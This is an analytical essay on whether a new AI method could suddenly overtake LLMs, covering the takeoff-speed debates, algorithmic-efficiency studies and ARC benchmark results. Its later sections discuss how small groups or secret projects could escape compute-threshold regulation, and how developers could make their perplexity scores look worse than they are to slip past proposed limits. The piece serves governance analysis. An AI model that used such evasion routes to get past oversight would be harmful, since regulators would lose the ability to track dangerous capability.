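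The two years in Byrnes's forecast begin roughly at the payoff, the point at which an approach does something valuable that rival approaches cannot. A method could remain a curiosity for decades before that and still fit the forecast. The starting point also moves as LLMs improve. They have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis since Byrnes wrote, so a new method now has to do more before anyone finds it impressive. This makes a short gap between "impressive" and "superintelligent" easier to believe, but partly because "impressive" now means something closer to superintelligence.

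### A slightly worse version first

The main argument against a sudden jump is older than this forecast. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) reasoned that somebody will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first, because it is easier to build, and that this version would already change the world enormously. He therefore predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano still gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, in which AI improves too quickly for the four-year doubling to come first.

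Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated how suddenly a new approach could overtake the old one. Yudkowsky accepted that weaker versions would come first but denied that they would have proportionate effects. He argued that an almost complete nuclear reactor existed an hour before the first working one and was useless. He also said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, but they don't build spaceships that get 10% of the way to the Moon. And he knew of no earlier digital currency that had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

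Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for being useful at science or engineering, so their lack of spaceships is little evidence of what happens when someone tries to build a useful mind. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expected it to rise more steadily. Yudkowsky objected that AI might differ from evolution for this reason, but that Christiano had given no reason to think the difference would make progress smooth.

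Yudkowsky's examples show that having 95% of the ingredients doesn't guarantee close to 95% of the effect. But a reactor has a sharp threshold because of the physics of chain reactions, and nobody knows of a similar threshold for learning algorithms. A more useful question is whether unfinished versions of a new AI method would be good for anything.

### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argued in response to Byrnes's essay that the first versions of a brain-like method would be inefficient. They might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, while already beating people at some tasks. Developers would then need time to remove the inefficiency. He expects that somebody would use a much larger cluster to train a system capable of automating big parts of AI research, and would do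 so more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

He also expects developers to combine the new method with LLMs. Even if brains learn little by imitation, a developer could still add a large amount of human text to get useful results sooner. The new method would then arrive as an improvement to existing products. He thinks a simple idea can also develop slowly. In his view, a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, yet it took years of research to develop.

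Greenblatt checked the comparison with AlphaZero against data from its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, a version of that program rose from about the level of the world's 1,000th best Go player to somewhat above the best. This was a gain of about 1.9 standard deviations, a measure of how far a player stands from the average, for less than a threefold increase in compute. He warned that comparing different times within a single run can exaggerate the speed of progress, and settled on an estimate of 2 to 4 standard deviations gained for every tenfold increase in compute. He estimated that going from a skilled player to one far above any human would take 30 to 300 times as much compute.

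For AI that matches the best humans more generally, he expects an improvement of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the same improvement of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute.

How quickly developers could scale up a new approach depends on how much compute its first good version needs. If it runs on one GPU, as Byrnes expects, a large university can supply 300 times as much compute, and the biggest AI companies already own 40,000 times as much. If it fills a large data centre, developers may have to wait for new ones to be built. Greenblatt concedes that the data centres built for LLMs would speed up the scaling.

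Byrnes replied that imitation would hinder more than help. He imagined a brain module that made a person automatically repeat what she had heard someone else say in the same situation, and thought it would get in the way of understanding. He agreed that predicting what other people will say helps us learn, but he considered that different from imitation. Greenblatt answered that the name doesn't matter as long as human data makes progress through the human range more gradual. Byrnes also noted that a hybrid no better than an LLM would not count against his forecast, which covers only the period after the new method does something LLMs can't.

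He then compared LLMs to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new approach to AlphaGo and its successors. This comparison fits Greenblatt's view better, as he pointed out. Go programs were already fairly strong before AlphaGo. By analogy, LLMs would first automate much human work, and the new approach would then need a year or two and vast computing resources to beat the best people.

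Another participant argued that evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm may consist of, say, 20 separate improvements. A system with only some of them should then already do something. A critic replied that engineers also developed the steam engine step by step, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may find that it doesn't work at all until the last piece is in. Byrnes accepted that partial versions could do something, but thought they would do nothing that existing AI couldn't.

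Experience so far supports Greenblatt's view on combining methods. Evolutionary methods and program synthesis, the two sidelined approaches with the clearest successes, have achieved them mainly in combination with neural networks. Developers have strong commercial reasons to try such combinations. Byrnes's method could be an exception if it can't use human text, but nobody can test that before the method exists.

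### Where the efficiency of LLMs came from

Byrnes began to answer Greenblatt's point about inefficient early versions, but stopped to ask what efficiency gains in LLMs had consisted of. Greenblatt said much of that information was proprietary. Research published since then partly answers the question.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023, that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. A new method that began 1,000 times less efficient than the brain and improved at that pace would take nearly seven years to catch up.

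*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky works, estimated much faster gains of 16 to 60 times a year, based on models from 2023 to 2025. At that pace, the thousandfold gap would close in about two years. A critic in the LessWrong discussion objected that the estimate depends heavily on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily look efficient by comparison.

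Neither average shows whether the gains came from many small improvements or a few large ones, which matters more for how suddenly the next approach might overtake the current one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained a small modern transformer, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute each weakened version needed to reach the same error. If an old method uses compute C and a new method matches it using C/f(C), the efficiency gain is f(C), which can vary with C.

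Most of the improvements each increased training efficiency by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the one from switching to transformers, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain in practice was only a factor of 7.9. Yet the estimate from Ho and colleagues implies a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing progress by comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older type of neural network for text, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. They extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly what a notable model used in 2023, and estimated that an early transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM at that scale.

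The other large gain came in 2022, when developers corrected how they divided compute between bigger models and more training text. This contributed a factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements together contributed a factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360 times, and the older estimate is 6.5 times as large. The switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, which counts each doubling equally.

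Progress in LLMs has been less smooth than the average rate suggests, because one new design, the transformer, did more than all the other improvements in the study combined. This helps the case for sudden change. But the study gives less support to the idea of a breakthrough on a gaming GPU, because the transformer's advantage at small scale was modest. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a similar pattern in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese LLM from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took less than a tenth of the GPU hours of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, but its most important innovations work best at large scale.

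The figure of 352 needs some caution because it relies on extending a trend a very long way. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million weights, far fewer than any leading LLM. They also say that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats such gains as only weak evidence that past progress is a bad guide to future progress, and says they could support arguments either for or against a software-only explosion in AI capability.

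Drawing on the same study, Byrnes estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026) that better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer, have made training at most about ten times as efficient since 2018. He first estimated three to five times, not counting the 2022 correction, but raised the figure after readers listed newer improvements that the study had not covered.

As a check, he looked at nanochat, a small LLM by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, but training it costs $73 instead of about $43,000. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could break down as follows:

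| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Adjustments to particular chips and set-ups | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

In this breakdown, which is only a plausible guess, better data plays a larger role than better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also includes data in what people call algorithmic progress, and describes the term as a bit of a misnomer for that reason.

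Byrnes takes the small gain from algorithms as a sign that researchers get close to the best a method can do soon after they start using it. He got this idea from Christiano, who usually disagrees with him about sudden change. In 2018 Christiano guessed that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and software tools of 2017, could nearly match the best AI of that year in about three years. That is about 60 person-years, not far above the top of Byrnes's range.

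Slow progress could also mean that large improvements exist but are hard to find. By 2017, researchers had been working on LSTMs for two decades and might well have thought they were near the limit for learning from text. The transformer then turned out to be far more efficient. Byrnes excludes such changes from his rule because he counts them as shifts to a new approach, but this makes the rule harder to test, since any large improvement can be counted as one.

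Byrnes's estimate also excludes the training that teaches LLMs to follow instructions and reason through problems, because it's hard to express as a gain in efficiency. One reader objected that this training had made LLMs capable of advanced mathematics and programming. It came years after the transformer and took a great deal of work. If a brain-like method needed even a few additions of that kind, 30 person-years would not be nearly enough. Byrnes calls the LLM case fairly weak evidence either way, and expects his method to need much less data and compute, which would make experiments faster.

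### The long run-up of neural networks

The argument gets most of its appeal from the example of neural networks, but slightly worse versions of them had existed for decades, from the perceptron to the networks that read bank checks in the 1990s. Neural networks had been commercially useful for well over a decade by the time they became the dominant approach to image recognition.

The change in image recognition was still abrupt. Someone who followed only the ImageNet competition saw small improvements in 2010 and 2011 and had no reason to expect AlexNet's large lead in 2012. A new approach can transform one task within a year.

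That success took much longer to spread to everything else. Ten years passed between AlexNet and ChatGPT, and another four before an LLM helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The compute used to train language models rose about ten-million-fold in a decade, as Gundlach and colleagues note, while thousands of researchers worked on the methods. If we count from 2012, when neural networks first did something on ImageNet that no rival could, Byrnes's two years would have been much too short.

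This history fits Christiano's prediction that weaker versions come first, but it is less reassuring than he might like. The check-reading systems of the 1990s were a slightly worse version of what came later, and most experts still didn't foresee it. Early versions are a warning only to people who can distinguish them from the many methods that work a little and never get much better. The transformer's modest advantage at small scale suggests that even specialists can find this difficult.

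Byrnes can reply that neural networks took so long because they depended on data and compute, and that a brain-like method would not. If he is right, their slow rise is weak evidence about how fast the next approach will develop. But then neural networks also can't serve as a precedent for a sudden jump, and the case for such a jump depends on his theory of the brain.

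## Whether a small group could overtake the leading labs

Even if a far better approach exists, a small group must do more than discover it to overtake the leading labs. A discovery here means a method that beats the old one for the same money. To catch up, the group needs AI as capable as the leading labs' best, and to overtake them, it needs AI that is more capable. To stay ahead, it must also keep those labs from using the same method with far more computing power. Stories about neglected ideas are mostly about discovery, which is the step small groups do best.

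### Bostrom's small team

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the size of the winning project in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Katja Grace (2014) explains in *Superintelligence 7*, a post for an online reading group, he thought the size would depend on how much of the work other people had already done in public. If most of the necessary insights are in open publications and software, a small team might be able to add the rest.

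Bostrom asked whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take over the world. In his historical examples, the leading project was usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. How much such a lead matters depends on the speed of progress. If two projects both double their AI's capability every year, one that is three months ahead has AI about 1.2 times as capable. If both double it every week, the project three months ahead has AI about 8,000 (2¹³) times as capable.

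He also distinguished the number of people who work on a project from the number who control it. A handful of people may control a company with thousands of employees, so a few people could gain such an advantage without being outsiders.

Paul Christiano replied in a guest note in Grace's post that new technologies usually spread because they are worth more when many people use them, so a small group will normally sell or lease what it has. If it keeps the technology to itself, it will still do further research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its advantage outweighs its small size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

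A 10,000-fold gain would make $1 billion worth $10 trillion, about an eighth of the world's output in 2014. One reader objected that a group would not need so much, since it could aim to match the world's armies or could steal. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold gain would still leave the group smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments were more likely to seize a rich company's assets than to let it rob everyone else. He took more seriously the possibility of a sudden change in which resources matter. If AI research capacity suddenly became most of what mattered, a company's share of the world's resources could jump from 0.01% to 90%.

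The 10,000-fold figure is for outcompeting the whole world. Overtaking the leading labs takes much less. A newcomer competing with a lab that has 100 times its budget needs a method somewhat more than 100 times as efficient as the lab's.

Grace quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who said that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw the choice of architecture, meaning a system's overall design, make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. He found that getting lots of details right mattered far more. If he is right, a small team with one clever idea would still have many other details to improve.

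Hanson, who had left AI research in the 1990s, seems to have been too pessimistic about architecture, and the transformer has since been a large exception to his view. But most of its advantage appears only in large models, so a group with little compute would have had trouble seeing how good it was. The transformer therefore adds little support to the idea that a small group could overtake the leading labs.

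### What a thousandfold saving buys

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, work out who benefits when training gets cheaper. In their model, an investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) operations, and the training method turns those operations into performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Cheaper chips improve f_h and better methods improve f_a. Both have been improving quickly. Training a program to classify ImageNet pictures with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

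This has two consequences. The *access effect* is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The *performance effect* is that any budget, including the largest, buys more performance. By 2021 a student could afford what had cost a laboratory $1,000, but the laboratory could also do more with its $1,000. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect capabilities to spread, but they expect the biggest spenders to stay ahead and usually reach new capabilities first.

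Suppose a small project has $1 million, an incumbent has $1 billion, and the small project discovers a training method that needs 1,000 times less compute. The table shows how much each would have had to spend on the old method to get the same result.

| Who has the new method | Small project | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $1 million | $1 billion |
| Only the small project | $1 billion | $1 billion |
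| Both | $1 billion | $1 trillion |

The discovery lets the small project catch up with the incumbent. To overtake it, the project needs a saving of more than 1,000-fold or a bit more money. Its lead lasts only until the incumbent learns the method and copies it, after which the small project is as far behind as it was at the start.

Copying the leader's approach takes time. One of Grace's readers understood Bostrom to think that a rival who closely monitored the leader might still need months to change its approach. The reader asked why a rival who could see the leader's code wouldn't just run it. Another reader suggested that the rival might be slow to accept that its own technology would lose, or that the code might be written for different computers. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still tested its first bomb four years after the Americans. But the Soviets also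 had to make plutonium, whereas an AI company already has its data centres.

The example assumes that the small project knows everything else the incumbent knows, which has become less realistic. Large developers employ many of the best researchers and often find improvements first. They also now publish less. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the design, data and methods behind GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. If the incumbent has secret improvements worth a factor of ten, the newcomer's discovery has to save a factor of 10,000 to catch up. Secrecy also weakens Bostrom's case for a small team, which depended on only a few pieces being missing and the rest being public.

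The example also assumes that the new method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. If the method works best with a lot of compute, as the transformer did, the incumbent gains even more by copying it.

Extra money matters less when performance is near a ceiling, because more compute hardly improves the result. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a company that spent a thousand times as much as its rivals could not do much better. A small group could catch up with the leading labs on such a task, but it could not overtake them.

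The strategic version of the argument is strongest if Steven Byrnes is right that one gaming GPU is enough for a human-level system and that superintelligence follows almost immediately. The leading labs' data centres would then be of little help, because the labs would have no time to use them. If the transition is slower, the group has to keep its method secret for months or years while it develops the system, and selling the results would give competitors a reason to look for the method.

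### AlexNet, OpenAI and DeepSeek

Three researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, used two GPUs to beat every other entrant in the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin. But their rivals were mostly other research groups, not companies that had spent a thousand times as much. The three researchers also published their method, so anyone could copy it. In March 2013 Google bought the company they had founded, and all three went to work there.

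They made the discovery and overtook the field, but they did not stay ahead as an independent group. The purchase also shows that an incumbent can hire the people who know a small group's secret instead of working it out itself.

OpenAI is a better example of a newcomer overtaking an incumbent. Researchers at Google published the transformer architecture in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, Google had no comparable product on the market. This fits Bostrom's idea that a newcomer can complete a project by building on other people's published work.

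But OpenAI grew a great deal in the process. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and cite a report that GPT-4 cost up to $100 million. OpenAI won by spending heavily on an approach that Google also used, and became an incumbent itself. It also didn't leave Google behind permanently. *Results*, the ARC Prize foundation's list of scores on its ARC puzzles, shows OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, just ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2%.

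In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1, a model that came close to the performance of OpenAI's o1 with much less compute than many people had thought necessary. DeepSeek published its methods and the model's weights, so the incumbents could use whatever was new.

DeepSeek has not overtaken the leading labs since. Its best ARC-AGI-2 score on ARC Prize's list is 78.1%, from October 2026, whereas Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 89.2% in June. On this test at least, DeepSeek was more than four months behind. Its success is a good example of the access effect. It also wasn't the kind of small group the argument is about, because it had thousands of GPUs and trained LLMs, as the leading labs do.

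### Two very small models

In June 2025 a Singapore start-up announced a result much closer to the argument's prediction. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) described a brain-inspired network with only 27 million weights, trained on about 1,000 examples. The network scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, the easier predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Posts about it on X drew more than four million views.

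The model consists of two networks that run at different speeds. The fast one updates its internal state several times, using the puzzle x and the current state of the slow one. The slow one then updates once, and the fast one starts again:

- at every step, z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)
- after every T steps, z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

Here z_L and z_H are the states of the fast and slow networks. An outer loop then sends the result back through the whole system to refine it further. Wang and colleagues compared the two speeds to fast and slow rhythms in the brain.

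ARC Prize tested which parts of the model mattered. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the model scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, using hidden puzzles. The first score was impressive for such a small model, but the two-speed design contributed little to it. When ARC Prize replaced that design with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the transformer came within about five percentage points without any special tuning.

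The outer loop mattered much more. One round of refinement added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. ARC Prize also retrained the model on only the worked examples from the 400 test puzzles, leaving out 560 other training puzzles. It still scored 31%, compared with 41% before, so most of its ability came from training on worked examples from the puzzles it would have to solve. The model also identified each puzzle by a label learned in training and couldn't attempt a puzzle whose label was new.

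A few months later, a single researcher at Samsung in Montreal got a better result without the biological inspiration. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) presented the Tiny Recursive Model, a single two-layer network with 7 million weights. The network stores the puzzle, its current answer and a set of intermediate numbers. It updates the intermediate numbers six times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats these steps many times. The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, better than most LLMs of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's leading models, scored 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2.

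This result won the top paper award in that year's contest, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). But one of Jolicoeur-Martineau's own tests gives some reason to doubt that more money would have improved the model. Doubling the number of layers, while cutting the repetitions to keep the total depth similar, lowered accuracy on very hard Sudokus from 87% to 80%. With only 1,000 training examples, the larger network may have memorized more of them, so the test doesn't prove that the method can't scale. Still, a method can threaten the leading labs only if it benefits from scale or needs very little of it.

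The small number of weights also makes these models look cheaper than they are. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that each model reuses the same weights, which reduces storage but not computation. The models also solve many rotated and recoloured versions of each puzzle and pick the most common answer. ARC Prize's test cost $1.48 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, including training.

Similar results are possible without the unusual design. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small transformer that trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming GPU and matched the recursive models on the public puzzles. So whatever made the tiny models good at ARC was fairly easy to reproduce.

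The leading LLMs, meanwhile, improved much faster. In December 2025, the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. By November 2026, GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 had all reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and between 93% and 96% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. The tiny models had been ahead of most LLMs on one kind of puzzle for a few months, but they could do nothing else, so they never came close to overtaking the leading LLMs in general capability.

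Still, they found something the incumbents had little reason to look for, because a company with enormous data centres gains little from learning how well a network can do with seven million weights. If there is an approach that needs far less compute, its early signs may appear in work like this, although a high score for a network's size is not enough to identify it.

### Small teams in 2026

The 2026 contest is better evidence for small teams. In 2025 the winners scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25%, and that three other teams also passed 85%. Chen's system ran offline, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026), so it could not query a commercial model during the test.

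GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5% in July. The two tests used different hidden puzzles, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but Chen was probably only a few months behind OpenAI. Chen caught up very quickly, on a test where the leading labs had little left to gain because scores can't exceed 100%.

For a short time in July 2026, one outside team did better than the labs had with their own models on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on the public games by itself. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reached 95% with the same model. Their software, Schema, had the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan.

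The outsiders' lead lasted about two months. In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on hidden games with a test setup adapted to it and 62.7% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize noticed that the model turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules, which is close to what Schema had made its predecessor do. OpenAI may have arrived at this approach independently.

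Chollet and colleagues had predicted that the AI companies would eventually build general improvements of this kind into their own systems. They had followed an earlier add-on, by a company called Poetiq, that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. An outsider who improves an incumbent's model is also in a weak position to overtake the incumbent, which controls access to the model and can release a better one.

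### Do the incumbents now search better?

According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano thinks AI companies care so much about useful abilities that they will make any easy change that improves their product tenfold. Scott Alexander gives the contrasting example of a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. Once it sets one up, sales jump from almost nothing to millions overnight. Such jumps require somebody to have overlooked something obvious, and Christiano doubts that profit-seeking AI companies would do so. Yudkowsky thinks the important step may be a "secret sauce" that turns a machine that doesn't think into one that does. That need not be an obvious change to anything the companies already sell.

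The leading labs can now also use AI to help them look for new approaches. Pilz and colleagues suggested in 2023 that if AI became good enough to speed up research on chips and training methods, the biggest spenders could run more automated workers, and more capable ones, which might make their spending even more efficient.

Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, has a 50% chance of completing a research task that would take a person three hours. If the chances are independent, it will complete ten such tasks in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. People check and correct agents' work, so this figure greatly underestimates what a team can do with them. But it shows why success at three-hour tasks is weak evidence of an agent's ability to develop a new approach by itself, which might take years.

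A leading lab that uses thousands of AI agents to improve LLMs may search that area extremely well and still learn nothing about learning methods that no one has asked the agents to try. The economic reasons that researchers crowd into the leading approach also apply to the people who direct agents.

Small groups can pay for AI agents too. Suppose each researcher uses $2,000 worth of AI a day at list prices. At 250 working days a year, that is $500,000 per person, or $10 million for a group of 20. Several new companies working on alternatives to LLMs have raised far more than this, though an unknown researcher with a strange idea could hardly afford it.

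Research agents let a group of 20 do work that once needed a much bigger laboratory, but they also let the bigger laboratory do more. The leading labs don't pay list prices for their own models, can use internal models that outsiders can't buy, and have more compute for running the experiments that the agents suggest.

Incumbents are probably now better than outsiders at finding new methods in any research direction they choose to pursue. The outsiders' best chance is a direction that the incumbents ignore, with a method that can be tested on a small budget. If the method worked, the group would still have to develop it from a promising experiment into something more capable than the best LLMs before an incumbent noticed. Once an incumbent noticed, it could use its own agents to copy the method.

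## Watching research for unexpected routes to powerful AI

An incumbent can copy a rival's method only after noticing it, and governments have the same problem. If a small group found a far better approach, officials could prepare for it or try to stop it only if they noticed the work in time. Under current laws on advanced AI, officials mostly watch for big training runs and big companies.

### Who falls below the legal thresholds

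The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news site 机器之心. Both laws require only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework.

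A cheap new method would fall far below these thresholds:

| Project | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of EU threshold | Share of California and New York threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gaming GPU running for a year | 3 × 10²¹ | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| A method 1,000 times as efficient, matching a 10²⁶ FLOP model | 10²³ | 1% | 0.1% |
| A run equal to one estimate of a human lifetime | 3 × 10²³ | 3% | 0.3% |

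The gaming GPU, which Byrnes thinks might be enough, would have to run for about 3,000 years to reach even the European threshold.

A richer newcomer could exceed the compute thresholds and still have too little revenue to face all of SB 53's requirements. At the 2025 price of about $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $67 million, which LeCun's AMI Labs could easily afford. With revenue below $500 million, such a company would have to report critical safety incidents but not publish a safety framework.

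The legal definitions may also leave out a new approach. SB 53 covers models trained on a broad data set and designed for many kinds of task, which may not include a system that learned by acting in a simulated world. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, for example because of what it can do. This helps, but somebody has to bring the model to the Commission's attention, and the Act exempts models built solely for scientific research.

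The thresholds already miss some leading LLMs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish better training methods because governments would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If leading models need less compute than people thought, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Another user replied that McCandlish had referred only to "most" models, so the largest may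 have used more.

### OpenAI's proposal to measure perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers agree on limits based on measurements other than compute, including perplexity. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, and N is the number of pieces, then

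perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ)]

A model's perplexity falls from 4 to 2 if the probability it always gives the correct next piece of text rises from 1/4 to 1/2. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss, the error that developers reduce during the first stage of training. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models have losses below 0.8.

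Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute for tracking LLMs, because it falls when developers find a better training method as well as when they spend more. But the proposal was still very incomplete. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's leaders endorsed the idea on November 30 without saying where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

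Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised OpenAI for publishing its scores and released Anthropic's. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, partly because it doesn't reflect later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's models provide the best example. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's version of a general capability index (137 against 149). A rule against losses below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

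In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure this gap using models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose about half as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier. If the same holds for the leading labs, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

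Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make their perplexity look worse than it is. Customers don't pay for good perplexity, so a bad score does a company little harm, whereas a bad score on a test of useful abilities usually means a worse product. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that assigned zero probability to the letter Z could still be very capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss a subtler one.

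### Can perplexity measure something that is not a language model?

Perplexity is defined only for systems that give a probability to each possible next piece of text. Many systems, such as AlphaZero and LeCun's world models, don't do this, so they have no perplexity on text unless somebody adds a component that predicts words.

The measure is hard to apply even to some neural networks. Larsen and colleagues ask what an auditor should do if a company trains a model to fill in missing words, or to predict several pieces of text at once. Kaplan mentions text diffusion as another case, according to 机器之心. One can often calculate an upper bound on a text diffusion model's perplexity, but that bound is not directly comparable with an ordinary LLM's score.

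Humans are a clearer example of the problem. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse than even fairly small language models at predicting the next piece of text. A perplexity limit that allowed those models would therefore also allow a human mind, and presumably a brain-like AI that was as good as people at science but no better than they are at predicting text.

Pachocki could reasonably answer that the proposal is meant for LLM developers and also allows other measurements. Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning and add tests of general ability and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Tests of ability suit a new approach better than perplexity does because they apply to anything that can attempt them. But they detect an approach only once it can do something, and in Byrnes's forecast superintelligence follows within two years at most.

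A limit on perplexity could also make it easier for outsiders to catch up. Larsen and colleagues point out that companies would keep finding better methods that the limit prevented them from fully using. Someone could leak or steal these methods. Larsen and colleagues would support the proposal more strongly if it also slowed research on pretraining methods.

### Secret projects and public toy models

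In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that governments could track the leading AI project fairly easily, because an agency can concentrate on the few projects with the most resources. Preventing all unauthorized work would be much harder, since a small group can make some progress with ordinary computers and some of the theoretical work needs only pen and paper.

Bostrom thought an agency could still identify most capable people with a long-standing interest in AGI, because they publish papers, attend conferences and know each other. A project designed to be secret would be harder to trace. It could pass as an ordinary software company unless someone read its code carefully. Bostrom expected that there would be too few skilled readers to check more than a few suspects. AI agents have probably eased much of that shortage by now, but the agency still has to obtain the code.

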